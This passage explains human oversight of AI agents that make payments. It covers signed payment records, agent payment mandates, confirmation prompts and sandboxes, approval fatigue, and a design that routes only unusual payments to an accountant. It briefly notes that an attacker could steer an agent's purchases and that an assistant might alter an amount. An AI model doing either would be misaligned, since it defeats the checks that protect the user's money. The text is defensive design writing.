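where $H$ is a hash of the payment details. The service checks the signature $s$ with Anna's public key before it sends the money. If the assistant changes the amount, the signature no longer matches. The model can't produce a signature itself, provided that it has no access to the phone.

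Agent payment protocols apply this idea to shopping. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, the signed records are called mandates. One kind covers a specific purchase that the user has seen. Another sets conditions in advance, such as a maximum price, for purchases the agent makes while the user is away. The second kind is more convenient but gives weaker evidence that the user wanted a particular purchase, because an attacker may still influence what the agent buys within those conditions.

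A signature also can't show that Anna read the screen. If she approves 50 payments in a row without looking, the service will have 50 valid signatures.

### Confirming or confining

The July 2026 Model Context Protocol specification recommends that there "SHOULD always" be a person who can deny tool calls. Some developers find confirmations annoying and prefer sandboxes. Evidence from Claude Code largely supports them, at least for frequent prompts, because people stop reading them.

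A person can also oversee an agent by watching and interrupting it, so the recommendation doesn't require a prompt for every call. Anthropic found that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt Claude more often. This kind of oversight suits programming, where a user can often see an agent going wrong and undo its changes, but a bank transfer may be complete before anyone reacts.

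Sandboxes have a similar limit. A coding agent can do most of its work inside one, but a payment has to take effect outside it. The company therefore needs both fixed limits and a human approver for payments, and the approver should see only unusual cases. Code could commit a payment automatically if the supplier's account hasn't changed recently, the amount matches a purchase order and the total is under the daily cap. A new supplier, a changed account or a mismatch would go to an accountant. If 57 of 60 monthly payments are routine, the accountant sees three approval screens a month and has time to check each one properly. For a changed account, that means phoning the supplier on the number in the company's records, not the one in the email.
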